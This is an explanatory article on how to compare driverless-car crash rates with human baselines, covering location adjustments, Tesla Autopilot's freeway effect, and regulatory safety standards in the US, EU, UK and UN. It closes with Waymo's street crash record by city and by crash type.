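The adjusted baseline is the crash rate people would have had if they had driven where the fleet did. Suppose a city has a downtown, where people crash 8 times per million miles, and suburbs, where they crash 4 times. People drive a quarter of their miles downtown, so the city's average is 5. If a robotaxi fleet drives three quarters of its miles downtown, the adjusted baseline is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. A fleet that crashes 6 times per million miles has a rate 20% higher than the city's average but about 14% lower than the adjusted baseline.

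Chen and colleagues applied this to 21.9 million of Waymo's rider-only miles on streets, up to June 2024. The human rate of police-reported crashes rose 38% in San Francisco, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, and 14% in Phoenix, from 4.31 to 4.91. In Los Angeles, the human rate of injury crashes rose 34%, but the rate of serious or fatal crashes did not clearly change.

The effect of the adjustment changes over a fleet's history. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighborhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, so the adjustment lowered the human baseline. As the service spread to the busier northeast, the adjustment began to raise the baseline. In the Phoenix area, Waymo's first driverless minivans stayed in suburban Chandler, where the adjusted rate was almost the same as the county's.

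Time of day matters too, though less. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Crashes that deployed an airbag were about one and a half times as frequent per mile during those hours as on average. Matching Waymo's hours raised the human rate by 16% for airbag crashes and 5% for injury crashes. Chen and colleagues made this adjustment with 2016 traffic data for San Francisco only, and couldn't combine it with the adjustment for place. Waymo's published comparisons adjust only for place, and leaving out time of day probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

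The method's logic is sound, since a fleet that works in the busiest parts of town should be compared with the human crash rate in those parts. It's reasonable to be wary, because Waymo's own staff devised the method and it mostly widens Waymo's lead. But Waymo publishes the miles and human crashes for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

Scanlon and colleagues still use county averages as their freeway baselines, but they recommend a similar adjustment for freeways, where a fleet's miles may cluster on certain stretches or at certain hours. If robotaxis use freeways mostly near city centers and in the evening, the county average is probably too low for them, but nobody can be sure until someone does the calculation.

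### Tesla's Autopilot and the freeway effect

Tesla's crash figures for Autopilot, its Level 2 driver-assistance system, are a well-known case of a mismatched baseline. Since 2018 Tesla has published these figures and compared them with the US average and with figures for Teslas that people drive themselves. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, cars on Autopilot averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

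Goodall worked out how much of this came from the roads. Researchers at MIT had recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which he treated as freeways, made up 93% of the Autopilot miles and 30% of the manual miles. For drivers in general, he used SHRP 2, a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of 3,500 Americans between 2012 and 2014. They drove 28% of their miles on freeways and had 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles there, compared with 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as many.

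Road choice alone can therefore make driving look much safer. People who drove 93% of their miles on freeways, without help from any system, would have about 413 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with an average of 668 for all driving. Their crash rate would be 38% below average even if they drove no better than anyone else.

Goodall then removed this effect from Tesla's figures. In early 2021 Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its crash rate was also 2.01 times as high off freeways, this average breaks down into 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere, because 0.93 × 22.3 + 0.07 × 44.9 = 23.9. With the national mix of roads, the rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The same adjustment raises the rate for manual driving only from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's advantage that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters the average advantage shrinks from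 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot has a higher crash rate than manual driving.

The direction of the change is more certain than the 10% figure. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, but Goodall's ratio of 2.01 comes from a broader group of crashes. For airbag crashes alone, the SHRP 2 rates were 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere, which would leave nothing to adjust. But those rates are based on only about nine crashes, and Scanlon and colleagues found higher airbag crash rates on streets than on freeways in all five of their areas. So Goodall's assumption is reasonable, but his result could easily be off by several points.

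Goodall also found that Tesla owners were mostly in age groups that crash less than average. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This hardly matters when comparing Autopilot with other Teslas, but it does when comparing Teslas with the general public. He judged that a direct comparison with the public was impossible because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

In January 2023 Tesla changed the baseline for past years, merging manually driven cars with active safety features and those without. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, recovered the old figures from an internet archive. In early 2021 the rates had been 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with safety features and 102.2 without. Since most drivers leave the features on, the merged rate should have been close to 48.8, but Tesla gave 101.6. It also lowered Autopilot's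 rate for that quarter from 23.9 to 21.6. Autopilot's rate had been 51% lower than that of manual driving with safety features, and was now 79% lower than that of manual driving in general. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data, and could not tell which was right.

Tesla has since improved its comparison in some ways, but it still publishes the old kind. Its Autopilot report for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. In November 2025 Tesla published a report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that people also use on streets. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called the report's separation of highways from other roads a good start, but pointed out that the average US car in the comparison is more than 12 years old and that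 the Teslas "without active safety" are from before 2014.

Tesla's 2026 figures come from Electrek and from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The right-hand column shows them converted to collisions per mile.

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving, with a person supervising | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
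| A person in a Tesla with active safety features | 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| A person in a Tesla without them | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 1.52 |

Tesla's headline comparison is between the top and bottom rows, a factor of eight. About 80% of that difference in collisions per mile is between the average US driver and a person driving a Tesla with active safety features but without Full Self-Driving. This is hard to see in the middle column, where the step from 2.2 million to 5.3 million miles looks larger than the step from 660,000 to 2.2 million. For this reason the RAVE checklist recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash. Tesla does avoid the unit error, since it describes its US average as based on the number of vehicles in collisions.

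Tesla's most useful comparison for freeways gets less attention. Its *Article 39* dashboard compares Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, by class of road. According to EVwire, the reduction in major collisions was 68.8% on arterials, 49.6% on urban roads, 44.7% on highways and 40.3% on local streets. On highways, a manually driven Tesla therefore has major collisions about 1.8 times as often as a supervised one, far below a factor of eight.

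Like any Level 2 record, the 1.8 figure also reflects the person at the wheel. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office questioned Tesla's broader claims, including one of "85% less crashes".

### Which drivers belong in the baseline

Even a perfectly matched baseline has to include some drivers and leave out others. A Virginia Tech study, *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), lists choosing a human benchmark as one of the difficulties with the idea that being safer than humans is safe enough.

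Most baselines include all drivers, from careful commuters to drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars. Waymo defends this choice on the grounds that it reflects the status quo. If the aim is to find out whether crashes fall when driverless cars join the traffic, current traffic is the right comparison. All drivers together are also the only group for which both crash and mileage data are available almost everywhere.

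One alternative is to compare driverless cars only with recent human-driven cars, which protect people better and often brake automatically. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did this with insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which implies that drivers of the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims than drivers overall. That difference hardly matters when a fleet has 90% fewer claims, but a fleet that only matched the average driver would have about 25% more claims than drivers of the newer cars.

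Ride-hailing drivers are arguably the closest match for a robotaxi, since they do the same job in the same places, but the data on their crashes are poor. California's ride-hailing companies don't report crashes to a common standard, and their reports don't say whether a crash caused an injury. A University of Michigan team recorded 5.6 million miles of ride-hailing in San Francisco, but Scanlon and colleagues found that the team's data had too little information on damage and injuries for a comparison with driverless cars.

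The most demanding baseline is what Goodall called "model driving", by a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver whose crash rate he put at two thirds of the average. A fleet that matched the average driver would crash 50% more often than a model driver, and a fleet ten times safer than average would be 6.7 times safer than a model driver. If the two-thirds ratio held on freeways, the injury baseline would drop from 0.7 to about 0.47 per million miles in Phoenix and from 2.4 to 1.6 in Atlanta. Legal tests that refer to a careful driver raise the same problem of turning good conduct into a number.

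Waymo's model of a good driver, called NIEON for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", is sober and already looking at the hazard. Waymo uses it to test how well its software avoids collisions. The test can show which driver is better at avoiding a given collision. But it starts when a dangerous situation already exists, so it leaves out how often a careful person would get into one and can't give a rate of crashes per mile.

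Calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers requires knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody records this. Traffic counters count passing cars but don't detect whether the drivers have been drinking. How much the missing mileage matters depends on which kind of bad driving the baseline leaves out.

Suppose 100 vehicles crash in 100 million miles, and 30 of them had drunk drivers. If drunk people drove 1% of the miles, the sober crash rate is 70 ÷ 99, or 0.71 crashed vehicles per million miles. If they drove 5%, it is 0.74. The sober rate barely depends on the share of miles driven drunk, because sober people drive nearly all the miles either way. It does depend on the number of drunk drivers in crashes, which Waymo says is also hard to estimate locally.

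Attention is harder to handle. The same person may watch the road for one mile and read a message during the next, so there is no separate group of attentive drivers whose miles could be counted. If 40 of the 100 drivers who crashed were inattentive, the attentive crash rate would be 0.67 times the overall rate with inattention at 10% of all miles, and 0.86 times with inattention at 30%. Cameras in cars can help, and SHRP 2 kept random clips of ordinary driving as well as crashes. But it covered only about 34 million miles, far too few to estimate fatal crash rates or rates in a single city.

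### What the RAVE checklist asks for

Under the RAVE checklist, researchers should pose a specific question and then choose a baseline that fits it. The checklist doesn't specify one correct group of drivers. It gives "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" as an example of a question that is too broad, because it leaves open which crashes, drivers and roads to compare. A question about police-reportable crashes in the same area is much better.

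Under the checklist, researchers who can't remove a bias should show how much the result changes with different assumptions, or choose the assumption that makes the driverless car look worse. In a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues counted a crash as police-reported even when it was unknown whether police were investigating. The checklist's lead author and three of his co-authors worked at Waymo and two others at its rival Cruise, so the industry helped write its own rules. But the rule about unfavorable assumptions works against the companies, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which doesn't sell cars, also took part.

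None of this helps with operators that don't disclose their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in federal reports on driverless cars with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. This method can include every operator that files reports, and it can show, for instance, whether hitting the car in front accounts for an unusually large share of driverless cars' crashes. It cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people.

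## What "as safe as a human" can mean as a standard

A driverless fleet with 0.6 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles on Phoenix's freeways would be 14% safer than the average driver there, whose rate is 0.7. But its rate would be more than a quarter higher than that of Goodall's "model driver", which is about 0.47. If the fleet had to be ten times safer than the average driver, its rate would be more than eight times the limit of 0.07.

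The owner's claim that the fleet is safer than a human and a critic's claim that it is less safe could both be true. Governments and researchers have proposed several standards that would settle the question differently. The least strict require only that total harm go down, while the strictest require a tenth or a hundredth of the human crash rate.

### Less total harm than human driving

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving. Under the second rule, authorities should license automated systems only if they expect "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission also called "a positive balance of risks". Engineers now call this positive risk balance. Under the third rule, risks that technology can't remove are acceptable as long as the balance is positive. According to Koopman and Widen (2024),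 in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, German carmakers in particular have used positive risk balance as their guide to acceptable safety ever since.

A strict reading of the German rule excludes parity with human drivers, because "diminution" means that harm has to fall. Koopman and Widen use a looser definition, under which a computer driver must be no less safe than a human and ideally safer, so parity is enough. The two standards differ very little in terms of crashes, but a company has to prove an improvement to meet the German one, and only that its cars aren't worse to meet the looser one.

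The rule is about total harm, so a large gain on one kind of road can offset a loss on another. Suppose a fleet drives the same mix of roads as Americans did in 2024, with 35% of its miles on freeways. It has 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers on streets, but 50% more on freeways. Its overall death rate would be 0.49 per 100 million miles, 58% below the human rate of 1.18. The risk balance would be clearly positive, even though freeway travel would be more dangerous than with human drivers.

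Harm can also shift from one group of people to another. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves deaths, but everyone it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would find this acceptable, and Koopman and Widen argue that the public would probably also reject a noticeable rise in harm to any other identifiable group. They mention road workers, an important group to consider on freeways. A fleet that prevented many rear-end collisions but hit more people in construction zones could have a positive risk balance and still be hard to defend.

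Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy." Suppose people have a crash rate of 1.0 when driving today's mix of old and new cars, and 0.7 when driving new cars with automatic emergency braking. A driverless system in the same new cars has a rate of 0.9. Total harm falls by 10%, but all of the gain comes from the braking, and the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen conclude that positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient.

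### No unreasonable risk

American law sets no maximum crash rate for driverless cars. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 is meant to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of crashes, deaths and injuries. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards for things like brakes and airbags. NHTSA can order a recall for a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

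California also requires a permit to deploy driverless cars. To get one, a company has to certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict the permit if it decides that they aren't. When the department barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it acted on specific incidents rather than a crash rate.

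In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman explains why a recall system can miss a high crash rate. A recall starts from a particular fault, such as an airbag that doesn't deploy or a robotaxi that drives into flood water. Regulators don't usually recall a car that crashes more often than others if the cause is unknown. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average licensed 18-year-old. The cars would miss subtle signs of danger and rely too much on quick reactions. The roads could become much more dangerous, but there might be no defect to fix.

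Conversely, a fleet that has 90% fewer crashes than human drivers can still have a specific, fixable fault that regulators consider unreasonable. A fleet can therefore pass either the American test or positive risk balance while failing the other.

The European Union uses the same phrase but defines it by comparison with human driving. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a risk is unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". A system as safe as a human driver passes this test because its risk is not increased. The comparison has to match the conditions the system was designed for, so a service that runs on motorways (freeways) should be compared with human driving on motorways.

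The regulation is in force but covers only some uses, such as vehicles that carry passengers within a set area or along a set route. The Commission amended it in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment removed a limit on the number of vehicles that authorities can approve for automated valet parking.

A footnote in the regulation suggests that, for new systems, companies could consider a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Companies may use other measures if they can show that the risk is no higher than that of comparable human driving.

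If traffic averages 65 miles per hour on freeways and 25 on streets, the American death rates for 2024 come to about 3.6 deaths per ten million hours on freeways and 3.8 on streets. Freeways are much safer than streets per mile, but at these assumed speeds they are hardly safer per hour, because an hour on a freeway covers many more miles. Measured by the hour, the EU target would require an improvement of somewhat less than fourfold over American drivers on both kinds of road, and a smaller improvement over European drivers, who have lower death rates.

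The regulation also contains tests of single maneuvers, and some of these ask for more than human ability. One covers a vehicle that cuts in front of the driverless car, a common event on freeways. The car must avoid a collision if, at the moment of the cut-in, the time left before impact is longer than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. The 6 is the car's braking in meters per second squared, 0.1 seconds is its reaction time, and 0.3 seconds is the time it takes to reach full braking. If the car is going 60 kilometers per hour faster than the vehicle that cuts in, the limit is 1.64 seconds. A person who needed a full second to start braking would need about 2.5 seconds. A car can therefore be required to beat people at this maneuver while its overall risk only has to match theirs.

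Under the EU system, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and the authorities assess them. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to this when the rules were still a draft, arguing that regulators should set the acceptable level and manufacturers should have to show that they meet it.

Waymo's position is close to the regulatory idea of unreasonable risk. The company holds that its safety case, not crash statistics alone, determines whether its cars are safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The evidence can include hazard analysis, simulations, track tests and driving on public roads.

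This position is reasonable because a crash record exists only after the cars have driven, and it describes the software they used at the time. Koopman warns that every software update, equipment change or new service area can weaken predictions from past data. Koopman and Widen add that a bad update could affect every car in a fleet at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. The weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to launch the cars writes it, and outsiders can check a crash rate more easily than a long internal argument.

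### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares driverless cars with good drivers rather than average ones. The Act requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which the transport secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. According to the UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that "road safety in Great Britain will be better" with them than without them.

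A fleet could achieve either aim without the other. The Phoenix fleet from the start of this section would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would crash more than careful ones. A fleet that matched careful drivers but was so cheap that people gave up trains for it would make each mile safer than a mile with an average driver, but people would drive more miles, and total deaths might rise. Koopman thinks lower prices would probably increase driving, and he prefers to judge the whole transport system by deaths per head of population rather than deaths per mile.

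The legal idea came partly from the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain. In 2022 they put forward three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer, so the Commissions left the choice to the government.

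The UK government published a draft statement on June 17, 2026, that made "careful and competent" the minimum standard. The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published a day later. The government had not issued a final version by then.

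Most of the draft's ten principles describe behavior. Cars should anticipate hazards, behave predictably, respond safely to the emergency services and obey traffic law, including temporary restrictions at roadworks. The cars that entered closures on Route 101 would have broken the roadworks rule even though nobody was hurt, but those incidents would not count against them under positive risk balance.

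The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. It said that British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful results soon, police collision data are unreliable in some regions, and crash results arrive only after the decision to authorize a vehicle. It also said that safety varies by type of road, which makes it hard to choose a fair benchmark. A government could deal with that last problem by setting a separate benchmark for each type of road, but the shortage of data is harder to overcome.

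The government reasons that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers, and that the roads will then become safer. The first inference is weak because an examiner can watch a car signal, yield and keep its distance, but may never see the rare situations that cause deaths. Koopman and Widen put Britain's death rate at one per 192 million miles. To address this, the Act requires the government to check every year whether both aims are being met once the cars are in use.

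"Careful and competent" is also vague. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a definition for automated lane keeping under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. In British research, some members of the public suggested the advanced driving test as the benchmark. Either standard would be far more demanding than one any sober, attentive license holder could meet.

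Countries may soon share the standard. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved two regulations for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that supporters included China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. One, a UN Regulation, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

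The UN Regulation requires "as a general concept" that the system's safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver." It isn't in force yet. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027. American support for the global text doesn't make it American law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US delegate said only that her country would publish the draft for public comment.

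Like the British draft, the UN texts don't set a number. They rely more on safety cases, manufacturer audits and on-road monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies "competent and careful". One company might test its system against a mathematical model of a careful driver, and another might work from a list of good behaviors. The guidance doesn't treat either method as better, so two companies could meet the same legal standard at quite different levels of safety.

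### The reasonable driver, crash by crash

Koopman and Widen have also proposed a test that needs no crash rate. After each crash that an automated vehicle has caused, a court would ask what an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have done in the same situation. The company would be liable for how the car drove only if the car did less to reduce the risk than that driver would have.

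The idea comes from the law of negligence, which already applies to people. Koopman and Widen define negligence as failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A driver who has gone 30 years without a crash is still liable for running a red light, and they want the same rule to apply to computer drivers.

Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, and in five of the 20 an attentive person would have stopped in time. The fleet has 80% fewer crashes, so its risk balance is strongly positive. Under the reasonable-driver test, however, the company is liable for all five and can't use the overall reduction as a defense.

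The test can also be more lenient than a crash rate. If a fleet crashed more often than people do, but an attentive person would also have crashed in each case, the company would owe nothing. Yet something about how or where the cars drive must be putting them in danger more often. A court could look at how the car got into the situation, but it's easier to judge the last few seconds than a habit that is slightly risky over millions of miles. Waymo's NIEON model has much the same limitation.

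The test's main advantage is that it works from the first crash, long before a fleet has driven enough miles for statistics. It also needs no separate baselines for freeways and streets, because the circumstances of each crash include the road. The main drawback is that a court can apply it only after someone has suffered harm, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to let a new service start. It also wouldn't have applied to Waymo's cars on Route 101, since they didn't crash.

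Koopman has since set out a longer list of conditions, all of which a fleet should meet. One sets a stricter human baseline, requiring cars to be as good at avoiding crashes as a competent commercial driver. He also argues that a company shouldn't excuse a crash just because another driver was to blame. A driverless car has failed, for example, if it had time to stop for someone running a red light but didn't.

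### Ten or a hundred times safer

Koopman has argued that driverless cars should be at least about ten times safer than human drivers once they are on the road in large numbers, mainly because of uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how safe a new system is before it has driven a great many miles, and the human baseline varies with the place, the road and the driver. Engineers deal with similar doubts by adding a margin, often making a well-understood structure twice as strong as it needs to be. Doubling the steel in a bridge roughly doubles the load it can bear, but a software company has no equally simple way to add a margin, because doubling the amount of software mostly doubles the number of errors.

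He also argues that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers could still lose the public's trust, because news outlets cover driverless crashes more than ordinary ones. He adds that courts may treat the fleet's crashes as product defects, which could expose the company to claims over the whole fleet.

Koopman's figure of 100 is a target for designers. If a team aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers but overestimates their safety by a factor of ten, the cars will still be ten times safer. The same mistake by a team aiming for parity would put cars on the road that are ten times as dangerous as human drivers.

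In 2024 the human death rate on American freeways was 0.56 per 100 million miles, or one death in about 180 million miles. A tenfold improvement would mean one death in about 1.8 billion miles, and a hundredfold improvement would mean one in about 18 billion. On streets, where the human rate was 1.51, a tenfold improvement would mean one death in about 660 million miles. The same multiple therefore requires a much lower risk on freeways than on streets.

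Requiring a large multiple also makes comparisons simpler. If a fleet has a tenth of the human crash rate, it hardly matters whether the baseline includes drunk drivers or old cars. But Koopman and Widen point out that such a standard requires cars to be much safer than they need to be to beat human drivers. A freeway fleet with half the human crash rate would have a positive risk balance and beat Goodall's model driver, but it would fall far short of a tenfold improvement.

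Koopman sets a lower bar for letting a fleet operate. In his more recent essay he says that cars that are on average no worse than human drivers are good enough on that measure, and that regulators shouldn't hold them back to wait for further gains. The cars would still have to meet his other conditions, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not breaking traffic rules without good reason. This is compatible with the tenfold argument, which gives designers a margin above the public minimum of parity with human drivers.

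### What the public asks for

The best-known estimate is that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. It comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2018), which surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half were randomly assigned to answer questions about human-driven cars, and the other half answered the same questions about self-driving cars. Each question gave a level of risk, such as one death per a certain number of kilometers or people. Respondents said whether they would never accept it, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept or fully accept it.

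The researchers calculated the multiple by comparing the two groups rather than asking people directly how many times safer the cars should be. This is a strength, because people asked for a multiple may just pick a round number. But the sample was made up of people in one Chinese city who were easy to reach, and it is now more than eight years old.

In the same survey, half of the respondents accepted self-driving cars only at a risk 350 times lower than the current global rate of 17.4 traffic deaths per 100,000 people. In a country the size of the United States, that would be about 170 deaths a year, compared with roughly 40,000 now. If self-driving cars have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones on this measure too, respondents would accept human driving only if it were 70 to 90 times safer than it is. But people get into cars every day, so the answers probably describe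 an ideal rather than the level of risk at which people would refuse to ride.

Liu, Yang and Xu used the results to propose three bands, borrowed from industrial safety. Cars less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable, cars four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and cars about a hundred times as safe, which is close to the safety of trains and airliners, would be broadly acceptable. Cars between one and four times as safe don't fit neatly into any band. A fleet slightly safer than human drivers on freeways would be in that range.

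In three studies with 4,566 participants in all, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people want self-driving cars to be very safe before they will use them, and gave two psychological reasons. People tend to distrust a machine's decisions more than a person's. Most people also think they drive better than average, so a car that is as good as the average driver won't impress them. The studies asked about intentions, though, and people who have taken a few driverless taxi rides may answer differently from people who have only read about them.

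In a classic 1981 study of how drivers rate themselves, the psychologist Ola Svenson questioned about 160 students. He found that 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the more skillful half of their group. At most half of any group can be there, so many were wrong.

Most drivers can have a crash rate below the average. Suppose nine drivers each have a crash rate of 0.8 and the tenth has a rate of 2.8. The average is 1.0, and nine of the ten drivers are safer than that. Real crash rates probably follow this pattern, because a small number of drunk, reckless or inexperienced drivers cause a large share of crashes. A driverless car that matched the average would crash more often than those nine drivers, although replacing all ten drivers with it would leave the total number of crashes unchanged. Some of the public's resistance to parity may therefore be reasonable, because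 a careful driver who switched to such a car could be taking on more risk.

Newer British research suggests the same, though it is mostly about wording. In six workshops that the UK government commissioned in three locations, participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and liked it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that setting the standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support, even though safety wasn't a priority for many respondents. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favored the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, but respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't represent the public.

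Liu, Yang and Xu asked about driving in general, and their respondents judged levels of risk rather than multiples, so it is unclear how the result applies to freeways. If people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers by a fixed multiple, a fleet on American freeways would need a death rate of about 0.11 to 0.14 per 100 million miles. If they instead accept the same level of risk on any road, a fleet that only matched human drivers on freeways, at 0.56, would be more acceptable than one that halved the human death rate on streets, to about 0.76.

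### How each standard treats freeways

Most of these standards don't mention road types, and the few that deal with them do so indirectly. The tenth principle in the British draft says that comparisons with people should use data from "comparable locations and circumstances" and from drivers who are unimpaired and not distracted. For a freeway service, this suggests a baseline of careful drivers on freeways. The same principle calls for data that represent British drivers, which matters because Britain's death rate on all its roads, one per 192 million miles, is slightly lower than the American rate on freeways alone. A car that only matched Americans on freeways, their safest roads, would therefore be a little worse than the average for all British driving.

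The EU regulation goes further than the others in treating motorways separately. It sets specific requirements for entering and leaving them, and its pedestrian tests for motorways differ from those for urban and rural driving. But its general definition of unreasonable risk refers to roads only through the phrase "comparable transportation services and situations".

The table applies each standard to one imaginary fleet that has 80% fewer crashes per mile than the average driver on streets and the same number on freeways.

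| Standard | How it deals with road types | Result for the imaginary fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Not at all; it adds up all harm | Passes easily because of the streets |
| Unreasonable risk in US law | Not by crash rate; regulators look for specific hazards | Passes unless regulators find a particular fault |
| EU regulation | Compares similar services and situations, and has separate motorway tests | Passes, with nothing to spare on freeways |
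| UN Regulation | Leaves the method of comparison to each manufacturer | Depends on the manufacturer's method |
| British draft principles | Ask for data from comparable places and from unimpaired drivers | Probably falls short on freeways, where careful drivers crash less than average |
| Reasonable driver | Judges each crash on the road where it happened | The company is liable for each crash it caused that an attentive person would have avoided |
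| Ten times safer | Not at all, unless someone sets a baseline for each road type | Fails on freeways and on streets |

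## The record of driverless cars on streets and on freeways

The hypothetical fleet in that table has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers on streets and the same number on freeways. Waymo's real fleet has a similar record on streets. It drove 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. By Waymo's count, it had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Nobody has published a comparable figure for freeways.

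### Waymo's street record by city

The table shows how many vehicles were in crashes with any injury per million miles driven. Waymo adjusts the human rates for unreported crashes and for where in each city its cars drive.

| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
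| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's highest crash rate in any city is 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest human rate is 3.4 times the lowest. How much Waymo reduces crashes therefore depends mostly on how often people crash in each city. The reduction is largest in San Francisco and Atlanta, where people crash most, and smallest in Los Angeles and Phoenix, where they crash least. People crash even less on Phoenix's freeways, at a rate of about 0.7. If Waymo's cars had the same rate on those freeways as on Phoenix's streets, 0.56, their rate would be only 20% lower than the human rate.

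The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo's rates imply that its cars had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo had none in the other three cities and lists a 100% reduction for each, but in Atlanta human drivers would have had only about two. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two more serious crashes turned up, the reduction would drop from 95% to 91%, which would still be very large.

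### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type and estimates how many people would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
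| Lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, 389 are intersection crashes and about 143 are pedestrian and cyclist crashes. Almost two thirds of the benefit on streets therefore comes from kinds of crashes that are rare on freeways, so the 82% is a poor guide to what the same cars would achieve there.

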